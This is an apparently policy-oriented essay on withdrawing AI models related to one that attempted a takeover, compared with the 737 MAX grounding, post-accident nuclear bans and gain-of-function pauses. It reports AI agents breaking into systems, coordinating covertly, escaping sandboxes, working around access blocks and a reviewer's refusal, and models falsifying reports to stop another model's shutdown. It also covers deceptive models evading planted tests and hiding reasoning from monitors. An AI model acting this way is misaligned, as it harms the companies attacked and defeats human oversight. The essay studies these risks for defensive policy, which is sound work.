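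The safest reviewer is therefore a model from a different developer, trained on different data, although most large models are trained on much of the same internet data. Staff can also plant a few known traps to see whether the model reports them, and check a random sample of its findings by hand. These tests are good at catching carelessness but less reliable against a deceptive model, which might recognise the planted traps and report them but not the real ones.

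Companies could avoid much of the problem by keeping offline copies of their systems and retaining staff who can reinstall them without AI. Since July, OpenAI has moved partly toward relying on AI, using its own models to search its key infrastructure for weaknesses. This is reasonable when the models are trustworthy and attackers are also using AI, but the models would be the wrong tool if they were themselves under suspicion. Storms and broken equipment kept Ukraine's operators in practice at running the grid by hand. Software companies don't get such regular practice, so they would have to schedule drills in which staff rebuild a system with every AI tool switched off.

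## Withdrawing related models: OpenAI's model family and the Boeing 737 MAX

Even after people have stopped an AI and repaired the damage, its developer will probably have other models in use that share weights, training data or training methods with it. These models may have done nothing wrong, and thousands of businesses may rely on them. Aviation regulators faced a similar decision in 2018 about whether to ground the others after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed. They let the rest of the fleet keep flying, and another MAX crashed less than five months later.

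### Why one model's attempt casts doubt on others

Training a base model on a huge amount of text is very expensive, so developers usually make several models from the same base through further training. If a dangerous goal formed in the base model, every model made from it may have the same goal.

Models built on different bases can still learn the same bad habits if the developer rewards them similarly. OpenAI found that several of its models, including the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, had in rare cases learned during training to contact other agents through improvised channels. It suspects that this came from their deliberate training in teamwork.

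A new model can also learn from material an older one left behind, such as transcripts of its work or files on a shared server. OpenAI trained the main model behind the July attack while earlier agents' message board was still running. Nobody outside the company knows whether that model then supplied training data for other models, because the inquiry by Wijk and colleagues did not cover that question. OpenAI has since promised to filter AI-written training data more strictly.

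As a rough illustration, suppose that each of a developer's models had a 2% chance of having a dangerous goal before one of them attempted a takeover. Investigators now think there is a 30% chance that the attacker's goal came from the base model it shares with a sibling, in which case the sibling has the goal too. Otherwise the sibling's risk is still 2%, so its overall risk is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 31%. If the sibling passes a test that catches four in five dangerous models and never fails a safe one, its risk falls to about 8%, which is still four times what it was before the attempt.

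### Whether a whole generation is safe or unsafe together

People disagree most about the 30% in that example, and Evan Hubinger would put it much higher. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the online post that led to the exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, Hubinger argues that aligned and misaligned AIs will hardly ever exist at the same time. Training an advanced model costs so much that most people will use copies or adaptations of a few. Companies that train their own will tend to imitate whoever succeeded first. Adapting a general system to a particular job mostly changes which job it does and leaves its underlying aims the same.

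If Hubinger is right, a takeover attempt by one model is a reason to distrust every advanced model of its generation, and there may be no safe model to switch to. Otherwise, a developer can withdraw a few closely related models and keep the rest.

One commenter objected that AI systems may share algorithms but not the data companies use to adapt them, and that alignment depends heavily on this data. Hubinger replied that this adaptation matters only up to a point. When asked whether this applied even to GPT-3, Hubinger limited the argument to systems that pursue a goal fairly coherently, and was unsure about that too.

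The same commenter thought people would learn from failures and build the next models differently. Hubinger expected many organisations to keep copying methods that others had already found unsafe.

Another objection is that models could all be misaligned without sharing a goal. Humans are very alike and still quarrel, and even identical copies might each want something for themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that misaligned AIs would all attack together. It matters less when deciding whether to withdraw related models, because a related model can be dangerous even if its goal differs from that of the model that attempted the takeover.

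Events in 2026 give Hubinger some support. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped from sandboxes during internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from rival companies seem to share a tendency to break rules, though perhaps not to the same degree.

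### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can even pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a number and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

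Misalignment, a more serious trait, spread the same way. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A developer therefore can't rely on filtering out bad content to clean up data from a suspect model.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the separately built models Qwen and OLMo. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, Qwen chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher had answered a broad enough range of questions.

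*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason not to overrate the danger. The researchers found subliminal learning only with LoRA, a form of training that uses less computing power because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, they worked with small open models. Cloud's team got reliable results from OpenAI's models through the company's own training service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works.

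The effect also depended on context. In one trial, Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, under a short instruction that began by telling the student it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers with the same instruction and 13% without it. Anyone who tested it without the instruction would have concluded that it was almost normal.

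Reinforcement learning can pass on traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had one model score another's answers and found that the scores alone could pass on the scoring model's trait. This worked for some pairs of traits but not others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often also acquire traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the original trait could miss what a related model has learned.

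The models in these experiments mostly passed on favourite animals, and none passed on anything as complicated as a plan to seize power. The results are a good reason to count a model as related if it learned from the suspect model's output or scores, especially if the two share a base model, but they are not strong evidence that the related model is dangerous.

### What OpenAI withdrew in July 2026

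OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. According to its technical report, by 23 July it had shut down everything that used the family of research models behind the attack and locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It moved the family's saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys.

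On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model. The next day it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had overlooked because it was little used. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and any of them can run. OpenAI controlled the systems these models ran on, and no customers were using them, yet it took nine days to find the last one.

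GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale throughout. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5% of the attack to it, which would be about 35 of the 700 agents. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. Sol's share depends partly on how many Sol agents took the test, so the low figure doesn't show that Sol was less inclined to join in.

OpenAI's case for keeping Sol is that the agents ran without the safeguards in its public products. When OpenAI tested models on the same kind of task with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, their tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by more than a hundredfold. The argument is reasonable as long as the safeguards hold. But they don't change the model's underlying tendency, and anyone who stole the weights could run Sol without them. Keeping Sol also benefited OpenAI financially, since it earned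 money and the research models did not.

### How OpenAI treated Astra

The agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July used a different research model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product. OpenAI did not withdraw that family. It argued that Astra was a distinct model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

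Instead, it restricted how staff could use Astra. The company paused some training and put many Astra jobs on hold until they met stricter security standards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, and required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company resumed a large training run on 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 46 days after the related model's intrusion.

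OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on tests that resemble the July incident. Each figure is the share of trials in which the model misbehaved or, in the last row, considered something that might lead to misbehaviour.

| Behaviour, without the usual safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target when stuck on a very hard hacking task | 55% | 0% |
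| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access block | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Considered contacting other agents during hacking tasks | 43% | Under 4% |

If these results hold outside the tests, they count against Hubinger's view, because changes in training seem to have greatly improved a model whose close relative had just broken into its developer's systems. The results also confirm that Sol shared the tendency behind the attack. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after the incident and says it did not build training exercises to match the test, which makes Astra's score more convincing.

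A model that scores zero may still misbehave. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in July, and at that rate 200 out of every 20,000 would misbehave. OpenAI warns that the test used only two planted targets, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It also found Astra better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details there, which makes any misbehaviour harder to spot.

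### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and the fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

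In late 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The estimate assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault. The public did not learn of the estimate until a year later, through a congressional committee.

Fifteen crashes is an appalling number, but the FAA could still think it had time, because they would be spread over the fleet's whole life. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the fleet will fly 144,000 aircraft-years, or about 9,600 per crash. The roughly 300 aircraft in service that winter would fly only about 110 aircraft-years by early March, so the estimate implied about a 1% chance of another crash by then. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Either the FAA was extremely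 unlucky or, more probably, its estimate was far too low.

China grounded its MAX aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA said the same day that it had no basis for a grounding, but ordered one on 13 March after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. The grounding eventually covered all 387 aircraft in service.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. Boeing had rewritten MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time it was triggered, and never to overpower the pilots. Airlines also had to separate some wiring, train their pilots in simulators, and make a test flight with each aircraft before it carried passengers. European regulators did their own review and cleared the MAX in January 2021. Boeing had estimated its costs at more than $18 billion by January 2020,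 ten months before the US grounding ended.

### Why AI models are harder to ground

Investigators could trace both crashes to one program, MCAS, and one faulty reading. Thousands of older 737s could keep flying because they did not have MCAS. OpenAI has identified several patterns in training that contributed to its agents' behaviour, but it cannot repair the model by removing a single part. It has to retrain the model and then infer from tests whether the behaviour has gone. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

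Regulators knew where every MAX was and which airline operated it, but they could not do the same for every copy of an AI model whose weights anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in its investigation. Cloud companies could refuse to run a suspect model, but they would need a way to recognise altered copies. A rival developer might also have trained its own model on the suspect model's outputs without telling anyone.

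Airlines could replace the MAX with older 737s or Airbus aircraft, though they lost money and cancelled flights. A hospital that has built its appointment system around one AI model may have no replacement ready. Its staff would have to rewrite the instructions they give the model and recheck the results. If they chose another model from the same developer, it might be closely related to the suspect one. The pressure to leave a model running increases as customers depend on it more.

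In other ways, AI models are easier to withdraw than aircraft. A developer that runs a model on computers it controls can switch it off for every customer within minutes. It can also restrict a model without withdrawing it, for example by cutting off its internet access but letting it answer questions. A chatbot without tools can still do a lot of useful work, unlike a partly grounded aircraft.

The developer must also decide whether to let other AI models help with the withdrawal. A 2026 study of "peer-preservation" put models in situations where doing their job honestly would get another model shut down. Some gave false reports or interfered with the shutdown to protect the other model, without being told to. The situations were artificial, so the study does not show how often this would happen in real work. Still, it is a good reason not to let a related model test the suspected model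 or search for its remaining copies. This could soon be a practical problem for OpenAI, which expects AI models to do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

### What a workable rule would specify

Governments and developers would need to agree on a rule for withdrawing related models before an attempt, because afterwards any argument would be about a particular company's products. The rule should specify what triggers it, who decides, and how closely a model must be related to the suspect to be withdrawn. Any model that took part in the attempt should count as a suspect, however small its role. In a real takeover attempt, that would include a model in GPT-5.6 Sol's position.

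One possible version matches the response to the closeness of the relationship.

| Relation to the suspect | First response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, or a version made from them | Stop all use and training | None; retire it |
| Same base model, different later training | Cut off tools and internet access | Investigators find the cause, and the model passes outside tests |
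| Different base, but trained on the suspect's output or scores | Monitor closely and stop using that data | Retraining without the data, or outside tests |
| Similar methods, different developer | Test within days | Stays in use unless it fails |

The table is only as reliable as the developer's records, so each company would need an up-to-date list of every saved version of its models, where each is stored, and which models supplied its training data or scored its answers. With one, OpenAI might have found the last version on the first day. Developers should also keep an encrypted copy of the suspect model for outside investigators to study under tight controls. Investigators could not do this with OpenAI's main model.

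Customers who provide essential services could apply for exemptions, but each exemption should expire after a few weeks. These customers should also keep a replacement from another developer ready and practise switching to it.

The tests for return should be new to the model, cover many different contexts, and come from people who do not work for the developer. The rule should also state how many trials a model must pass. For example, a model that completes 3,000 trials without a failure probably has a true failure rate below 0.1% under those conditions.

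The most important choice is who has the burden of proof. After the first MAX crash, the aircraft kept flying unless someone could show that it was too dangerous, and it was grounded after the second crash until Boeing could show that it was safe. After a first AI takeover attempt, the developer should have to prove that closely related models are safe, because a second attempt might succeed. This rule would sometimes keep a harmless model out of use for months. It would also give developers a reason to play down early incidents, so the developer should not be the one to decide whether an attempt has taken place.

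## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, governments held back nuclear power for between 19 months and almost 39 years, and Germany still does. By comparison, the United States let the 737 MAX fly again after 20 months. Doubt about the cause cannot explain the difference, since experts broadly agree on what went wrong in each case. The amount of harm does not explain it either.

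### The three accidents

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, water pumps failed at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but a pressure-relief valve stuck open while control-room instruments indicated that it had closed. Staff did not realise that cooling water was escaping, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

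Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island. On 26 April 1986, operators in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test when a reactor surged out of control and exploded. Its design allowed the power to rise as cooling water boiled away, and it had no strong building around it to hold in the radiation. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people. UN agencies estimated in 2005 that radiation might ultimately kill up to 4,000 of those most exposed.

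On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted. About 160,000 people left their homes. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation, but local authorities attribute more than 2,000 to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

### How long each country held back

The table shows the time from the first decision, or from the accident if there was no decision, until a government or parliament allowed nuclear power to resume.

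| Country | What stopped | From | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permits to build new reactors | 1979 | 2012 | 33 years |
| Sweden | All nuclear power, by a 2010 deadline | 1980 | 2010 | 30 years |
| Italy | All nuclear power | 1987 | 2026 | 39 years |
| Ukraine | New reactors | 1990 | 1993 | 3 years |
| Belgium | New reactors at once, existing ones by 2025 | 2003 | 2025 | 22 years |
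| Germany | All nuclear power, in stages | 2011 | Still in force | 15 years so far |
| Japan | Restarts after routine inspections | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| China | Approvals of new reactors | March 2011 | October 2012 | 19 months |

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot meant giving up nuclear power eventually, and parliament then set a deadline of 2010. Six reactors were running then, and the plan let the owners bring six more into service, so Sweden had twelve by 1985. It had closed only two of them, at Barsebäck, when parliament voted in 2010 to allow replacements.

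Sweden has still not built a new reactor. In June 2026 the state decided to take a 60% stake in a company that plans three small reactors near the Ringhals power station (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). Another company has asked for state support to build two large reactors at Barsebäck (World Nuclear News, *Fourth application for Swedish state support for new nuclear*, 2026).

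Italy had built four reactors by the time of Chernobyl. The government took the result of a November 1987 referendum as a rejection of nuclear power, although the referendum did not directly ask voters whether to close the reactors. The last ones closed in 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

Italy's Senate gave final approval to a nuclear law in September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) cites a poll in which about 55% of Italians supported new kinds of reactor, with support highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the law gives the government 12 months to write the rules for proposing reactors, but does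 not itself authorise any.

**Japan** shut down its reactors without banning nuclear power. Reactors there have to stop for regular inspections, and after the Fukushima accident the authorities would not let them start again. By May 2012 all of them were off. Two ran for about a year from that summer, but the first to restart under new safety rules did so in August 2015. By October 2026, 15 had restarted, out of 54 before the accident, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a survey by the website Nippon.com.

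TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, had to wait much longer than its rivals to restart a reactor. It restarted its first, at the huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, in January 2026. In November it postponed the second restart after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors in September 2026, after it emerged that the company had falsified data on how well they would withstand an earthquake.

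China stopped approving new reactors within a week of the Fukushima accident while it inspected its plants and revised its safety rules. Work continued on most of the reactors it had already approved. It began approving coastal reactors again in October 2012. China had 13 working reactors at the time of the accident and now has more than 55.

**Belgium** banned new reactors in 2003, with Green parties in government and no recent accident. The same law required its seven existing reactors to close by 2025. Parliament repealed the law in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*. Two more reactors still closed later that year, leaving two in operation. The state now wants to buy all seven from their owner, but in November 2026 the two sides still disagreed about the price and set a deadline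 of 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

The dates in the table understate the effect of a ban, as Belgium shows. A parliament can repeal a ban quickly, but a closed reactor may never reopen, and a new one takes many years to build. Italy's legal ban lasted almost 39 years, and the country will probably go without its own nuclear power for well over 50 years.

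**Ukraine** suffered most, but its pause in building reactors was one of the shortest. Its parliament halted construction of new reactors in 1990 and allowed it again in 1993, when the country was desperately short of energy. The undamaged reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last one ran until December 2000.

The need for energy helped end most of these restrictions. Belgium began negotiating to keep its last two reactors after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Sweden's energy minister, Ebba Busch, justified the new reactors by comparing the present with the energy crisis of the 1970s, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Swedish gov't to take direct stake in new nuclear reactors*. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restarted during a global oil crisis, although its pools for used fuel will be full in five years, according to Yamaguchi (2026) in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant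 highlights flaws*. The Italian and Japanese governments also cite the electricity that data centres will need.

### American orders collapsed before the accident

US reactor orders had already fallen sharply before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is the usual explanation for why the country stopped building reactors. Buyers, mostly electricity companies, ordered 129 reactors from 1971 to 1974 but only 13 from 1975 to 1978, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. They ordered none from 1979 to 2003. They eventually cancelled 124 orders, 53 of them before 1979.

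*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) argues that other problems together mattered more than the accident. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and by about 3% a year afterward. Power companies usually want 15% to 20% more capacity than they need to meet peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, so they had little reason to order new power stations.

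Interest rates also peaked at around 20% at about the time of the accident, which hurt reactor projects badly because they cost so much to build. Builders had often started work with as little as a tenth of the design finished. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, whose investors had to bear the cost of overruns. France, Germany and Britain also saw costs rise and projects run late, without an accident like Three Mile Island.

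*The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, takes the more familiar view that America's turn away from nuclear energy began with the accident. It blames the regulations that followed for soaring costs and the end of new construction.

Koomey and Hultman have the better case on new orders, because these collapsed in 1975, four years before the accident. The Breakthrough Institute has a stronger case on reactors already under construction. Companies cancelled 71 orders from 1979 onwards, and Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and caused delays. Even so, the number of working US reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. Nobody can know whether, without the accident, orders would have recovered in the late 1980s after interest rates had fallen.

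The other reactor at Three Mile Island was undamaged, but the accident kept it shut until 1985. This is the nearest nuclear equivalent to withdrawing a related AI model. The reactor then supplied more than 800,000 homes until 2019. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and weak growth in demand among the reasons for the more recent decline of US nuclear power. The owner announced plans in 2024 to restart the reactor.

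### Opponents had organised before the accidents

Accidents also get credit for laws that people had been demanding for years. Protesters were already fighting the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces any nuclear safety culture America has had to these campaigners, who learned enough engineering and law to find the faults in individual plants.

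Europe's longest-lasting ban on nuclear power came before all three accidents. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a newly built reactor, and Austria still has no nuclear power. Denmark's parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985, the year before Chernobyl, and did not agree to reconsider until May 2025. Refusing was easier for both countries because neither had a working nuclear power station to give up.

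In Germany, opponents occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975. The Green party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, entered the national parliament in 1983 and the government in 1998. In 2002 the government passed a law that would have closed the last reactor in about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010. After the Fukushima accident a few months later, it shut eight of the 17 reactors almost at once and agreed to close the rest by the end of 2022. Gas shortages delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

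Fukushima changed Germany's final date for closing its reactors very little from the one in the 2002 law. But it brought forward the closure of the oldest reactors and ended Merkel's attempt to keep the others running. If Germany had not already had a large anti-nuclear movement and a phase-out plan that politicians had worked out, the accident might have led only to a safety review, as it did in most countries with reactors.

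### Inspectors and treaties have outlasted most bans

American electricity companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within nine months of Three Mile Island, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO sends experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant and give it a private grade, which insurers consider when setting premiums. The companies had a selfish reason to accept this, because after 1979 each knew that an accident at a careless competitor's plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

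The NRC became stricter too. It placed at least two inspectors at every plant, improved operator training, and required emergency drills. In 1979 US reactors produced 58% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and by 2000 the figure was 88%. Better-run plants break down less often, so the new bodies probably contributed to this rise, but mergers and competition also pushed owners to keep their reactors running.

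Chernobyl led to an international treaty because the Soviet Union had kept quiet about the explosion for more than two days, until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires them to immediately report any radioactive release that could cross a border. In 1989 the companies that run reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which arranges inspections like INPO's around the world.

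All three institutions are still operating, after 47, 40 and 37 years. Of the bans that followed an accident, only Italy's has lasted nearly as long. Institutions like these last because they cost little and the industry benefits from them. A ban gets more expensive whenever energy is scarce, every new government has to decide again whether to keep it, and the companies affected have a strong incentive to fight it.

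An institution can last for decades without working well. TEPCO belonged to the operators' association for more than twenty years before Fukushima and still left its plant exposed to a large tsunami. Japan's regulator at the time was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced that regulator with an independent one in 2012, but Chubu Electric still falsified its earthquake data.

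### What Germany's closures cost

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated that closing more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. The estimate relies on hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model of which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

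That is lower than the cost of about $12 billion a year that Jarvis and colleagues first estimated in a 2019 draft. The draft's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year still circulates, for instance in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

Both versions conclude that the closures cost far more than they were worth. By a rough calculation, German reactors would have to be at least six times as dangerous as the world average for that to be wrong. If a severe accident cost €500 billion, well over twice Japan's official estimate for Fukushima, spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year to avoid one would be justified only if the chance of an accident were at least 0.6% to 1.6% a year. Spread over ten reactors, that is about one severe accident per reactor every 625 to 1,667 years. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation,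 or one every 10,000 years.

The result depends on the monetary value assigned to a human life, and the true cost is lower if the closures made Germany build wind and solar power faster. It is also easier to count deaths from coal smoke than to put a price on an evacuated region. But the calculation would need to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

### Why a pause on AI would probably be shorter

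Germany could replace its reactors because electricity is the same whatever produces it, but a company that has built its work around the most capable AI model may have only weaker ones to switch to. A country that banned the most capable models could let its people use foreign ones, much as Italy imported electricity from its neighbours' reactors. It would still face much of the danger it had tried to avoid, because a rogue AI can cross a border even more easily than fallout can.

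Competition makes a long pause still harder. AI developers can use each model to help build the next, whereas Germany's reactor closures did not make French reactors any better. Suppose the length of the tasks a rival's models can complete doubles every six months. If a country paused AI development for 19 months, as long as the nuclear halt China began in 2011, the rival's models could handle tasks nine times as long by the end. A government that feared this would probably end its pause early unless its rivals had stopped too. China's short halt, with inspections and then a return to building, is therefore a more likely pattern for AI than Italy's decades without nuclear power.

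Most of these governments were quicker to stop new reactors than to switch off working ones. This made little sense as a safety measure, because new reactors are usually safer than old ones. Stopping new models first would make more sense for AI, because the next model is likely to be more capable and so more dangerous if it is misaligned. But it would leave the existing relatives of the model that attacked in use. An accident would also change the law most in countries where a movement against AI already had a plan that politicians could adopt.

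The nuclear accidents had clear causes, which made it easier to decide when reactors could restart. Regulators could ask for better valves, better training or higher sea walls, and check that plant owners had provided them. After an AI attack there may be no similar list of repairs, so the length of a pause would depend heavily on whether developers have to prove their models safe or regulators have to prove them dangerous.

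AI companies could copy the inspection body more easily than the bans, and they have a similar reason to do so, because one company's disaster could bring restrictions on all of them. But most American electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing one another how they ran their plants. AI companies guard their methods from competitors, so outside inspectors bound to secrecy would suit them better than visits from a rival's engineers.

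Governments could also agree to report dangerous AI incidents to one another, and the 1986 treaty shows that they can reach such an agreement within months of a disaster. But violations of an AI treaty would be harder to detect. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, so other countries could catch a government that stayed silent. They would have no comparable warning if an AI copied itself out of a foreign data centre. In July 2026, even OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had broken into another company.

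## Research on dangerous viruses before and after COVID-19

Experts disagree about how COVID-19 began, though they broadly agree on what went wrong at Chernobyl. The virus may have passed to people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. The dispute matters for gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that could make it spread more easily or do more harm. If such work caused the pandemic, there is a strong case for stopping it; otherwise, the pandemic may be a reason to do more of it.

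### What the research is for

In a typical experiment, researchers change a few genes in a flu virus, or pass it repeatedly from ferret to ferret so that it adapts. They then test whether the virus spreads through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes the usual aims as predicting how viruses will evolve, designing vaccines and preparing for outbreaks. If a few mutations are enough to make bird flu spread between mammals, for example, health officials can watch for them in wild viruses.

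Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the best-known bird flu experiments, argues that gain-of-function research has already shown why countries need to stockpile bird flu vaccine, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). The term also covers many low-risk experiments. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who has advised the US government, thinks perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the most dangerous kind.

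The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubts that the results justify the risk. One mutation weakened a common flu strain in the laboratory but later helped the same strain in nature, so laboratory results can mislead people monitoring viruses for danger. In 2014 Lipsitch and a colleague estimated that high-security laboratories have about two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years have about an 18% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998^100). The infection might not spread, but if the virus had been altered to pass between mammals, it could start a pandemic. Some virologists replied that Lipsitch and his colleague had misread the infection data and overstated the risk.

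### Two pauses before the pandemic

The first pause followed two experiments in 2011, in which Kawaoka's team and a Dutch team made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Natural H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. US government advisers feared that terrorists might copy the experiments and asked journals to leave out some details.

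In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their attempts to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, though they went on testing natural strains. The pause lasted a year, during which the advisers changed their minds and voted to publish both papers in full. The researchers resumed the work in January 2013, arguing that governments had had time to review the risks, but researchers who depended on US funding had to wait for new American rules.

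Three accidents in US government laboratories led to the next pause. In June 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July, staff found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It then emerged that the CDC had sent out a dangerous flu virus by mistake. None of this was gain-of-function research, and nobody fell ill.

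That October the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Tests on natural viruses could continue. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten. The pause also affected safer work. The virologist Andrew Pekosz told Undark that all his laboratory's research on ordinary seasonal flu had to stop, perhaps because reviewers had misunderstood it.

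In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and had a committee review risky proposals one at a time. The committee's members were anonymous, and applicants found the process slow. One team asked NIH in February 2022 for money to study mutations in a weakened COVID-19 virus. The committee turned the proposal down in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long.

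### The rules since COVID-19

The US government tightened its rules again in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded experiments in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. More experiments now needed special review, including any on extinct viruses. According to The Dispatch, the policy exempted work on countermeasures, such as tests of antiviral drugs. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky experiments.

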